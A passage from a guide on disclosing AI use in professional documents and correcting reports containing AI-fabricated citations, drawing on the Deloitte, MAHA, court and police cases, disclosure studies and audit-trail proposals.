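Haber objects that the AI Act generally overlooks individual professionals who use consumer tools such as ChatGPT. Article 50 does cover some of them, since one of the Commission's examples is an unreviewed, self-published book on climate change. But it doesn't require a consultant who pastes ChatGPT's answer into a private memo to tell the client.

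### Journals and conferences

Academic publishers adopted disclosure rules earlier, so there is more evidence about whether people obey them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 allowed authors to use AI but required them to declare it, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without a declaration. By October, nearly 800 more journals required a declaration. Most journals that require a declaration ask for it in the paper itself, usually in the methods section. A few collect it through the submission system or a cover letter.

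Very few authors visibly comply with disclosure rules. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about 0.1%. The rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but they estimate that for every paper that disclosed AI help in that quarter, about 40 showed statistical signs of AI text. This ratio is rough because their method can't separate light polishing from wholesale drafting and can misclassify formulaic or non-native prose as AI text.

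Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. This doesn't count in favour of the policies, because 70% of the journals had one. If the papers were spread evenly across journals, the share would be about the same.

In a 2025 Springer Nature survey described in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), authors reported leaving around half of all AI use undisclosed. Among doctoral students and other early-career researchers, the share was more than three-quarters. Visible disclosures are becoming more common, but from a very low base. A search of one large index found 1,221 papers with a disclosure in August 2024 and 4,647 a year later.

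Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to add a section on AI use, and EMNLP included a place for it in the submission checklist. Asking all authors about AI use in a fixed place probably helps, although computer scientists may also be more open about it than other researchers.

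These statements rarely contain much information. Nearly all of those at ICLR mentioned editing the text, while about 2% mentioned generating synthetic data, which researchers consider far more important to disclose. One polished three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Shared authors, which Mohapatra and Pruthi had suspected, did not explain the repetition, and an AI detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. It is unlikely that all 95 teams used AI in the same way.

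### Public contracts

A client can require disclosure in the contract. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 526-page healthcare report for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, and it contained fake citations. According to the news site iAfrica, bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the buyer may assess AI-related risks before or after it awards a contract. iAfrica attributes the new terms to "the Canadian government", but they may be provincial, since the client was a province, so a bidder should check the tender documents to see whether they apply.

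A bidder's statement of how it intends to use AI helps a buyer choose between bids and set conditions. It can't identify the passages that need checking, because nobody has written the report yet. So the buyer should ask for a second statement when the report is delivered, covering how the consultant and any subcontractors actually used AI. Such a statement would have been useful to the Alberta lawyer who had to answer for a contractor's invented cases.

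### What a useful statement contains

The analyst might attach a statement to her draft that reads, "AI was used in preparing this report." She might instead attach a more detailed one: "On 4 March our approved assistant, version 5.2, searched for studies of text reminders and drafted paragraphs 12 to 19. R. Malik has opened every source cited in paragraphs 12 to 16. Nobody has checked paragraphs 17 to 19."

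After reading the first disclosure, a checker knows only that any of the 200 claims might have come from a tool. After reading the second, she can start at paragraph 17 and knows what to look for, because a tool that searched for studies may have invented some or missed others, whereas a tool that only shortened a paragraph is more likely to have dropped a qualification. If somebody later finds that this version of the tool handles citations badly, the authority can use the version number to look for everything else that version drafted.

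Official wording often encourages the first kind. The ACM, a large society of computing professionals, offers authors a sample sentence in which ChatGPT "was utilized to generate sections of this Work", followed by a list that includes text, tables, data and citations and ends in "etc." An author can comply by copying this sentence, without identifying which passages were generated. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, none of the four main computing societies gives specific guidance on what details a disclosure must contain.

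One proposed template for disclosure is based on a survey of 109 computer scientists. Authors would list the tasks for which they used AI, name the important tasks for which they did not, describe how they checked the output, and accept responsibility for it. In the survey, 71% wanted a declaration of responsibility, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements contained one.

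The template is a clear improvement on the ACM's sentence, but it would need changes to help anyone catch errors. It has no place to state which passages AI drafted, and it omits the model's name because fewer than half of the respondents wanted it. It also makes disclosure optional for finding literature, formatting references and editing for readability, because respondents rated these as rarely needing it. Those are the tasks through which fabricated citations enter papers. Topaz's fake reference came from an application he was using to polish his prose. A health authority should put these three tasks at the top of its form.

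Even careful people can leave things out of a disclosure. Mohapatra and Pruthi end their own paper with a model disclosure that covers the AI tool they used for writing code but omits Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that extracted and classified the 13,867 statements they studied. Their methods section does describe that use in full.

### What disclosure costs the author

Authors have a reason to be vague about using AI, because disclosing it can make people trust them less. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found this effect in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, 18% among investors in firms that disclosed AI in their advertisements, and 20% among clients of graphic designers. Softer wording, such as saying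 that a human had reviewed the output or that AI had only proofread, did not remove the drop. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

The penalty seems to fall more on the person than on the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) attributes Schilke and Reimann's result to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that people don't regard using AI as a proper way to do the job. It also describes work by Rae in which a label mentioning AI made readers think a text's author was less qualified but didn't change their trust in the text's quality.

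In later studies, the penalty depends on the wording and the audience. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave people short news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI, or a paragraph describing what the tool did and confirming that a human had reviewed the article. The single line did not lower trust scores. The paragraph lowered them for lifestyle articles but not for political ones, and 28% of people were willing to subscribe when shown it, compared with 50% when there was no disclosure. Still, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis said they preferred the detailed version. The groups were small, and everybody read the articles without a disclosure first, so some of the difference may come from the order.

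Some conferences now use AI reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers did not mark a paper down for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them did when it disclosed that AI had done all the work.

The closest evidence to the health authority's situation is an experiment by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, who tested public health messages on 1,500 people. When the message disclosed AI use from the start, people found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI afterwards, they trusted the institution much less. An authority that expects the truth to come out should therefore disclose AI use from the start, although lower retention is a serious drawback in an urgent health warning. The authority can avoid this choice by having a person write the warning or review it properly.

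### Do labels make readers check?

A general warning might still be worth a loss of trust if it led readers to check the sources. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, participants could spend a token to see the source behind each article. They did so for 31% of articles with no disclosure, 42% with a one-line disclosure and 46% with a paragraph-long one. But the token revealed only the logo and headline of the original story, and participants gave interest in the topic as a reason more often than trust. The result suggests that a label can make people curious, but it doesn't show that they would find an error.

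*Labeling AI-generated media online*, a study of AI-generated images on social media, suggests the opposite. In its two experiments, labels reduced people's stated intention to look for more information by 0.11 and 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers normally vary). They also reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25. Perhaps people who already disbelieve a post see no reason to investigate it. Both effects on information-seeking are small, and a stated intention to look something up is weaker evidence than a token spent.

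The bigger problem is that a label lowers belief in true and false statements alike. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people in which the words "AI-generated" cut trust in a news story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether or not it was true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the label lowered perceived accuracy by 2.66 points, again regardless of truth. Labelling false headlines as false lowered it by 9.33 points, but someone has to check each headline first.

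The Debrief reports that, in one experiment, 433 people rated accurate health posts as less credible when a label said AI had generated them, and often rated false posts as more credible when they carried the same label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that labelled messages were just as persuasive as unlabelled ones. Readers may therefore distrust a labelled text and still believe what it says.

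Many AI products carry a standing reminder to check important information. *Always Check Important Information!* (Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three experiments on how such disclaimers affect people's perceptions of AI-generated science texts and their authorship. Readers' perceptions of a text don't show whether they open its sources. A reminder that appears under every answer also doesn't help readers decide whether to check the 38% claim or one of the other 199.

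### The case against mandatory disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued against mandatory disclosure laws in general. Lawmakers like these laws because they cost them little and forbid nothing. But a disclosure works only if someone writes it accurately and readers notice it, understand it and change what they do. Most people sensibly skip disclosures because they meet far too many of them. Each new requirement looks reasonable alone but adds to the total, and lawmakers who have required a notice may feel that they have dealt with the problem.

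The evidence on AI disclosure fits this argument fairly well. Prajod and colleagues put their disclosures at the top of the page and told participants to read them, yet six of the 40 said they had missed or not read at least one. Some compared the longer version to cookie notices that people accept without reading. The 95 identical statements at ICLR show that authors can also treat disclosure as a formality. Florida's supreme court has in effect sided with the critics by replacing local disclosure orders with a representation that the cited authorities exist.

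A disclosure can help people trace errors even if almost nobody reads it when it appears. Suppose the health authority says in its published report that an AI tool found the studies cited in paragraphs 12 to 19. Two years later, somebody discovers that the 2023 trial never took place. A single attentive reader at another authority that relied on the report can then see which other claims came from the same search and check those first, without having to ask anyone.

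This reply justifies only specific statements. "AI was used" doesn't help the second authority trace the error, and neither does the label that Article 50 requires, which need not identify the tool or the task. The reply also justifies public disclosure mainly for outsiders, because the first authority could trace the same passages from its internal logs. It also depends on the statement being complete. If the analyst listed paragraphs 12 to 19 but omitted 30 to 35, people tracing the error would probably treat the omitted paragraphs as safe.

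### Why staff conceal AI use

An employee who worries about her reputation faces an unattractive choice. Let *d* be the trust she loses by disclosing, *e* the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and *p* the chance of exposure. If trust is all she cares about, concealment pays whenever

*p* × *e* < *d*.

Schilke and Reimann's experiments indicate that *e* is larger than *d*. Even if *e* were twice *d*, she would do better to say nothing as long as the chance of exposure was below 50%. That chance may well be far lower, since people in Long and colleagues' experiment did not suspect AI when a message was of professional quality.

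Disclosure can also be vague. Several of the researchers who helped to design a disclosure form for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) preferred to describe their AI use in abstract terms because they worried about how readers would react. One said they would "keep it high level". The researchers often saw the existing system as an honour system, because nobody verifies the statements.

The checker misses more errors when some AI text is unmarked. Suppose the analyst marks only half of the 60 AI-drafted claims, in line with the Springer Nature survey, and the eight errors in those 60 are spread evenly. The checker finds four errors in the 30 marked claims. The other 170 claims contain six errors, and she has time to check 30 of those claims, so she finds one more error on average. She finds five errors instead of eight, and may be overconfident because she believes she has checked all the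 AI text.

An AI detector would raise *p*, but detectors make mistakes, and a false accusation gives honest staff another reason to keep quiet. Lowering *d* is more promising. The authority can ask the same questions about every draft and accept "none" as an answer, so that filling in the form no longer singles anyone out. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* recommends something similar for journals, partly because a missing declaration is then easier to notice. Managers can keep the answers out of performance reviews and reserve discipline for people who give false ones.

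The detailed statement also needn't go to everybody. Checkers need to know which passages and which tool are involved, while the public can have one line with a link to the rest. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, 15 participants suggested this arrangement without prompting. Sometimes it is better to withhold part of the statement even from reviewers. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosing AI translation may reveal that an author is not a native English speaker, and they suggest hiding such disclosures until the review is over. A health authority could do the same for the people who judge its analysts' work, as long as whoever checks the translation still knows that a machine produced it.

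## Correcting published reports and decisions

Suppose the health authority published its report with all ten errors in it, and three months later a doctor writes to ask where she can read the 2023 trial of text reminders. Nobody at the authority can find the trial. By now other people have copies of the report and some have acted on it, so editing the file on the website is only a small part of the repair.

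The authority should stop further use of the report, recheck all of it, work out which conclusions still hold, choose a remedy, tell the people who relied on it, and look for copies. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte had to correct a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report cost about A$440,000 and examined the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Freedom-of-information requests later made much of the correspondence public.

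### Stopping further use

The authority can put a warning on its report within an hour, before it knows how the error arose or how many others there are: "The trial cited on page 31 does not exist. We are checking the rest of the report. Please do not rely on the 38% figure." Staff should also warn anyone about to base a decision on the report, and remove the report from the library that the authority's AI tool searches. The original file should stay available under the warning, because people who cited it need to see what they cited.

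A journalist's questions reached Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August 2025. According to the department's web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the corrected report is dated 26 September and went online on 3 October, six weeks after the questions.

Deloitte at first tried to play the problem down. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that on the afternoon of 22 August the firm proposed telling the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Two of those titles were of books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who said they did not exist. An interim warning avoids this mistake because the organisation states only that it is checking.

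### Rechecking the whole report

People report the errors they happen to notice, which may be a small share of the total. The journalist's first enquiry about Deloitte's report named four academic works. A second enquiry five days later concerned the main text, where Deloitte had quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The case number it gave belonged to an unrelated migration dispute. Department staff then found 59 potential errors in what *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* (Karp, 2025) calls a "quick review".

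Many of the 59 were small, such as a misspelled name or the wrong year. Others were serious, including references to sections of an Act that staff could not find. The review was also inconsistent. Deloitte had given an Ombudsman's report the wrong number in several footnotes, and the department's staff flagged the mistake in some of them but marked the same reference "accurate" in others. It would have been quicker and safer to check each source once and apply the result wherever that source was cited. The staff's notes mostly cover whether a source exists and is cited with the right details, so a source marked accurate may still not support the sentence that cites it.

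On 1 July, three days before the date on the final report, the department's staff had already sent Deloitte a list of formatting faults, including broken links in the footnotes. The references to invented books contained no links, so this check missed them.

Knowing what the AI did helps reviewers find errors, which cluster where it worked. Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that, after the review was complete, its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Both uses look safe, and in both the staff gave the tool material to work from. Deloitte said that people had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. A recheck should therefore cover every passage that an AI tool worked on after the last proper check, including passages it was only supposed to tidy.

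Two people should do the recheck separately, since comparing their lists gives a rough idea of what both have missed. If the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* errors are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*.

If the second checker found half of the errors the first one found, she probably found about half of all the errors. Suppose the health authority's first checker finds six errors and the second finds five, including three of the first checker's six. The second checker's five are then about half of the total, which gives an estimate of ten. Together they have found eight different errors, so about two remain. The estimate could be off by several with numbers this small. It will also be too low if both people find the same easy errors, and it doesn't count omissions that neither would recognise. Even so, there is good reason to keep checking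 if the two lists barely overlap.

### Testing each conclusion without the flawed material

After the recheck, someone other than the report's author should strike out every claim that failed and ask whether the remaining claims would lead a new reader to the same recommendation. The author shouldn't do this because they already believe the recommendation.

The authority can sometimes calculate the smallest effect that would justify the recommendation. Suppose patients miss 8,000 appointments a year, each wasting $40 of staff time, and a reminder scheme costs $50,000. A 38% cut in missed appointments would save $121,600, but the scheme breaks even at a cut of 50,000 / (8,000 × 40), or about 16%. The authority can then check whether its real evidence supports a cut of at least 16%. If the only real study found a 20% cut at one clinic, the case for reminders is weaker but may still justify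 a trial. If the study found 10%, the recommendation fails on cost.

Deloitte argued that the wrong references did not affect the substance of its report. It first said this in a letter on the evening of 22 August, about seven hours after the department asked for a response, writing that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". The final report had at least 141 footnotes, which would take one person about 14 hours to check at six minutes each. The claim lasted five days, until the journalist asked about the invented quotation attributed to the judge.

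The department did not accept the defence at first. On 8 September its deputy secretary wrote that the errors risked "undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis and recommendations. By October a spokesman was telling reporters that the substance of the review was retained and the recommendations had not changed. Between those statements, Deloitte carried out a further review under its own chief risk officer and confirmed its findings. Deloitte called that review independent, but a firm's risk officer is poorly placed to judge whether the firm's conclusions still hold.

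Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who found the errors, told the Australian Financial Review, in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025), that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis. His claim goes further than the evidence. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use an AI tool to analyse computer code. But Deloitte traced the false citations to the later formatting work, and an invented book title doesn't show that the code analysis was wrong.

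Rudge had some reason to connect the two. Deloitte added the code-analysis tool to the methodology of the corrected report, but its list of changes does not mention the AI formatting that had produced the errors. A reader who saw an apology for bad references beside a new admission of AI use would naturally assume that the disclosed use had caused the errors. An organisation that discloses AI use in a correction should name the use that caused the fault.

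Rudge's other objection is stronger. In Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, he said that the new version had five or more real references in place of some invented ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never rested on any particular source. The list of corrections that Deloitte sent on 22 August supports him. Six footnotes had cited one invented book, with page references ranging from 45 to 125, and Deloitte replaced it each time with the same real book chapter, without giving a page. It also replaced an invented article about lessons from the social security system with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office, introduced by "Cf", which means "compare" and doesn't imply that the source agrees.

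Burton Crawford and Janina Boughey are well placed to judge the report's use of the substitute chapter, which they co-wrote with another scholar. According to BABL AI's *Deloitte Report for Canberra Questioned Over Suspected AI-Generated Quote*, both said that the replacement references did not clearly support the report's claims.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Deloitte said that it had given the tool a complete source list, so an analyst may have read a real work whose details the AI then garbled. That seems to have happened with an article by Terry Carney, which existed under a different title. But the journalist objected that Carney had argued against the kind of rigid system that Deloitte cited him to support. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that flexible software could meet Carney's concern. Deloitte may be right, but a reader needs that argument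 to judge whether the citation supports the recommendation, and correcting the title doesn't provide it.

The defence works better for some findings than for others. Deloitte based its findings about poor documentation and system defects partly on the code, internal documents and interviews, none of which depend on Burton Crawford's books. A separate Ombudsman's report had also found that agencies were cancelling payments unlawfully, and Rudge himself hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions matched other evidence. Agreement with the Ombudsman supports the conclusion but doesn't repair the report's own argument for it. Nor does it correct the invented quotation, which misstated what a court had said about who must prove a debt and would have misled anyone who relied on it about an important point of law.

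An organisation that wants to use this defence should publish a short table listing each flawed reference, the claim it was cited for, and what supports that claim now. It should remove any claim left without support. It may add a source found afterwards only if somebody has read that source and rewritten the claim to match its findings.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends on which conclusions failed and whether anybody has acted on them.

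| Remedy | When it fits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Silent replacement | Spelling and layout slips that change no meaning | People with the old copy don't know that it differs |
| Corrected version with notice | Real errors, but every main conclusion still has support | Readers who never return to the page don't see the notice |
| Withdrawal | A main conclusion has lost its support, or nobody can yet tell | Users have no guidance until a new version appears |
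| Taking the decision again | Somebody acted on a conclusion that has lost its support | It may be too late to undo what happened |

Replacing a published document without notice makes later tracing harder, because two versions circulate under one title and people who quote them may each believe that the other has misread. It is tempting because it takes little effort and nobody has to apologise. A fabricated citation never counts as a layout error, even if it is in a footnote and deleting it changes nothing else.

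Withdrawal is the right default when a recheck will take weeks, because the authority can always put the report back. The main objection is that the report may contain urgent and correct advice, in which case the authority can republish only the verified part.

The table below compares five cases from 2025. The delay runs from the date of the document to the first known challenge.

| Case | Date of document | Who found the errors | Delay | Remedy | AI use admitted? |
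|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | 4 July | An academic, through a newspaper | At most 7 weeks | Two corrected versions and a partial refund | Yes, but the methodology named a different use |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland | May | A Canadian news outlet | About 6 months | Corrected citations promised | Yes, for a few citations |
| US "MAHA" report on children's health | 22 May | A news site | 1 week | Replaced file | No |
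| Judge Neals, New Jersey | 30 June | A lawyer in the case | About 3 weeks | Opinion withdrawn | Yes, in October |
| Judge Wingate, Mississippi | 20 July | The state's lawyers | 2 days | Order replaced | Yes, in October |

Press accounts disagree about when the Australian department published the report. Several say July, but 4 July is only the date on the report. The Senate was still trying to obtain it when InnovationAus published *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe*, and according to Austaxpolicy it was released after the Ombudsman's report. The public may therefore have had the department's report for only a short time before Rudge found the errors.

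According to the department's records, it asked Deloitte on 8 September to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because the firm had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. A month later, the Department of Finance told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is about 22% of the contract price. A refund compensates the client but doesn't help readers who quoted the invented judge.

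The Australian department posted the replacement report on the Friday before a long weekend, and newspapers called the replacement quiet. The web page did carry a notice, and Region reports that a statement from the department's secretary accompanied the new version. But the notice understated the changes. It described them as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte's covering letter also listed a revised summary of the court case and edits to the structure of the text. Deloitte had sent the department a marked-up copy showing every change, under the subject line "Not for distribution". Publishing that copy would have taken no extra work and answered most of the questions that followed.

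The first correction did not fix everything. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI Scandal* (2025) reports that within ten days academics were complaining of irrelevant citations in the new version. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter from its chief executive, who accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". On 3 February 2026, more than five months after the first questions about the report, the department replaced it again "to address identified corrections", which its page doesn't list.

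In Newfoundland, the Independent exposed the errors when it found at least four references that do not exist, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte accused once more of using AI-generated citations in $1.6 million report* (2025). Deloitte's Canadian firm said that it had used AI to support a small number of citations and that correcting them would not affect the findings, the same defence Deloitte gave in Australia. When Fortune (2025) covered the case in November, there was no public information about a refund. The province's new bidding terms require disclosure of AI use, which may help with future reports but does not correct the existing one.

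The American report came from the Make America Healthy Again commission, a group of senior officials chaired by the health secretary. The news site NOTUS found that several studies cited in the report did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and the government replaced the file. Some of the original links contained a marker associated with ChatGPT, but officials did not confirm that anyone had used AI. Calling an invented study a formatting problem gives readers no reason to check whether the claim it was cited to support is still true.

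Outsiders found the errors in all five cases. This is partly because an organisation that catches its own error may correct it without publicity. But it also suggests that an authority should make it easy for outsiders to complain, with an address on every report and a person whose job is to answer within a few days. Their questions can help the authority, as the doctor's question about the 2023 trial did.

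### When somebody has already acted on the error

Correcting a report doesn't change a decision based on it. The people responsible for the decision have to ask whether they would make it again given the remaining evidence.

The two American judges corrected their rulings differently. Julien Neals had allowed a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to go ahead, in an opinion with false quotations and misreported rulings. He withdrew the opinion and promised a new one, which left open again whether the lawsuit could proceed. Henry Wingate, who had issued the Mississippi restraining order with its invented ruling, replaced it with a corrected order that still blocked the state's education law. The original disappeared from the public docket. Both judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that staff had used AI, an intern in one court and a law clerk in the other.

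Withdrawal was the better choice in principle. A judge who keeps the result but replaces the reasons does what Deloitte did with its footnotes, and the losing side can fairly ask whether the reasons ever mattered. But Wingate's case was harder because his order was an emergency measure, and the law would have taken effect without it. He could have kept the order in force for a few days, left the original on the docket with a warning attached, and heard the arguments again.

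In early 2025 the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø proposed closing schools on the basis of a report that officials had prepared with AI. Before the final decision, journalists discovered that they could not find most of the research it cited. The municipality admitted the mistake and put the plan on hold. No school had closed because of the report, so the harm was mainly delay, embarrassment and the families' lost trust. During a consultation period, opponents have a motive to look up sources, much as the other side does in a lawsuit.

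In Birmingham, the correction came too late to change the decision. In October 2025 a safety group led by the city council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police intelligence mentioned trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told a committee of MPs that the error came from a web search, but in January 2026 he corrected this and said it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He retired shortly afterwards.

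By that time the teams had played the match without away supporters, so it was too late to change the decision. It is also hard to tell how much the invented match contributed to the ban. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the advice and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. A review that looked only for AI mistakes would have missed this larger fault, and deleting the one AI error might have left the recommendation unchanged and still wrong.

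When a decision can be retaken, different people should do it if possible, using a file without the flawed material. They should first record what they would decide if there were no earlier decision, and then consider the drawbacks of changing it. The organisation should tell the people affected about the review, because they may have evidence of their own and time limits for appeals may be running.

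When a decision can't be retaken, checking it is useful only beforehand. With one phone call, the safety group could have asked the police for a match report from the West Ham game.

### Telling the people who relied on it

A notice on a website reaches only people who return to it, so the authority should write directly to everyone it knows has used the report: its own board, the second health authority that copied the 38% figure, the journalists who covered it, and the operators of the databases that index it.

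A useful notice lets each of them see whether their own work is affected. For the 38% claim it might read: "Page 31 of our March report cited a 2023 trial which found that text reminders cut missed appointments by 38%. No such trial took place. We have withdrawn the recommendation on page 40, which depended on it. The other recommendations are unchanged, and the attached table gives our reasons. An AI tool supplied the reference and we failed to check it." The notice should carry a date and a contact address, and link to both versions of the report.

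By contrast, Deloitte wrote in a notice in its *Statement of Assurance* (2025) that it had corrected "those citations and reference list entries which contained errors" and that the changes did not affect the findings. Anyone who had quoted the document would have had to compare the two versions line by line to find out which entries were wrong.

An organisation has to give everyone the same account of what caused the errors. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew the cause. The employment department replied that nobody had told it about the AI, and asked Deloitte to correct the statement in writing. Finance learned of the errors from the press. Such disputes take up the time of the people who should be checking footnotes, and an organisation can avoid most of them by sending one dated statement to every official recipient.

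### Tracing copies

To find copies of a false claim, an organisation can start by searching for the claim's most distinctive words or numbers. The health authority can search its own files and the web for "38%" near "reminders", and look up which publications cite the report. Its distribution lists will show who received the report directly. Good internal records make this work much faster. The authority should also check translations, slides and press releases, which people often forget.

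Science has the longest experience of correcting published work, and the results are poor. Journals retract papers with unreliable findings and mark them so that others stop using them. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

Schneider and colleagues (2020) found that researchers were still citing a clinical trial of omega-3 supplements in 2019, although a journal had retracted it in 2008 for falsified data. Of 112 post-retraction citations whose wording the team could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction, and many of those described the trial in detail. The papers that cited the trial had themselves been cited more than 2,500 times. Not all of those later citations would have passed on the false result, but readers would have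 no easy way to tell which did.

Some citations of a retracted paper are harmless, such as those in a list of background reading. Authors may also cite a retracted paper because they downloaded it before the retraction and never returned to the journal's page. Any correction that depends on users returning to the source has this weakness. The problem is worse for a health authority's report than for a journal article, because reference software and databases can flag a retracted article automatically, while almost nothing does this for reports.

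Legal databases now warn readers more actively about rulings that discuss invented cases. The publisher can't delete an invented case's name, because it is part of the ruling. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw adds a note at the top of the document within a day or two, warning that it discusses unverified citations and that links to them are unavailable. Lexis began introducing a new notice in June 2026, with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. It plans to let users jump to the suspect citation and see what is wrong with it, such as a false quotation or an invented name attached to a real case number.

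Breaking the link matters more than the warning, because it stops a reader or a program from following the false citation. Both companies have occasionally failed to do this and linked an invented case to the real one with the same number. A reader could make the same mistake with the number Deloitte gave for the Australian welfare case, because that number leads to a real ruling about migration.

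As of 5 June 2026, a librarian had counted 889 rulings on Lexis with its older notice and 797 on Westlaw with its own. The two collections may not hold the same rulings, so Westlaw did not necessarily miss 92. The librarian's alert for marked rulings stopped working when Westlaw reworded its notice, and Lexis's new text was not yet searchable. An organisation should use the same words in every correction notice and put them in ordinary text, so that people and programs can find them.

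AI tools add a new kind of copy because they reword their source material. A search for the original sentence won't find a paraphrase, and the new article may not name its source. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Yi Liu (2026) tested whether false claims last longer when AI models write from earlier AI-written articles. Liu paired each of twelve facts with a false version. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and the false version placed it in Houston.

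Four models then wrote short news articles over five rounds. In each round, a model received twelve items, six supporting the false version and two supporting the true one. After the second round, Liu split the process into two branches. In one, two of the remaining four items were articles the same model had written in the previous round. In the other, outside material replaced those articles. Liu did not instruct the models to check facts.

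In the last round, with 96 articles in each branch, the results were as follows.

| The article | With outside material | With earlier AI articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 (2.1 to 13.5) |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.2 (−4.2 to 11.5) |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 | −8.3 (−22.9 to 6.3) |

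Liu concludes that reuse keeps errors in circulation but makes writers more cautious about them. A writer might report that "most community posts place the event in Houston" without endorsing the claim, but this still passes the false city on to the next writer. Only the first of the three differences is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the greater caution may be due to chance.

The rise in false claims came mostly from one model, Kimi-K2.6, which produced six of the seven additional articles. The other three models barely changed. Without any reuse, 85 of 96 articles contained false claims, which is unsurprising because the false version outnumbered the true one by three to one in the material supplied. AI models scored the articles, with the author checking samples, and a second model counted a smaller rise, from 79 to 84. The study is a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to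 have repeated the experiment.

A second test is more relevant to correction. Liu removed the false detail from the earlier AI articles, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location", and had two models write from them again. Across the twelve facts, the edits made almost no difference. In one set of runs, 36 of 48 new articles repeated the error without rejecting it when they were written from the original text, and the same number did so when they were written from the edited text. The detail kept coming back because the outside material still contained it. The test was weak because fewer than half of the earlier articles had an edit that met the conditions, and the rest were used unchanged.

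The result suggests that the health authority should not correct only its own page. If the second authority's report and a dozen news stories still give the 38% figure, an AI tool that searches the web will probably find it and repeat it. The authority should first correct the versions that have been copied most, even if they are not its own.

The authority should also write that no such trial took place, and avoid vaguer wording such as "questions have arisen about the figure". In Liu's terms, the vaguer wording leaves the claim unrejected, so a later writer can pass it on as one side of a dispute. This is an inference, because his experiment did not include correction notices. The authority can easily test it a month after the correction by asking a few AI tools about text reminders and reading what they cite.

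## Keeping audit trails and learning from incidents

How quickly the health authority could answer the doctor's question about the 2023 trial depended largely on what its staff had recorded in March. An audit trail is a record of how people and tools produced, checked, approved and published a document. It lets the authority look up the sentence, see which tool wrote it and list everything else that came from the same search, rather than rely on the memory of an analyst who may have left. Haber recommends keeping records of checks at the interception stage, and adding incident reports and regular reviews at the resilience stage.

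### What to record

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose putting technical events, such as a change of model version, and human decisions, such as an approval, into one dated sequence. Their scheme mainly follows an AI system from training to daily use. An organisation that publishes documents needs a similar record for each document. For the 38% claim, it might look like this:

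| Entry | For the 38% claim | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The analyst, 4 March | Whom to ask |
| Tool and version | Approved assistant, version 5.2 | Which other documents may have the same fault |
| Prompt | "Find evidence that text reminders work" | Whether the request encouraged a guess |
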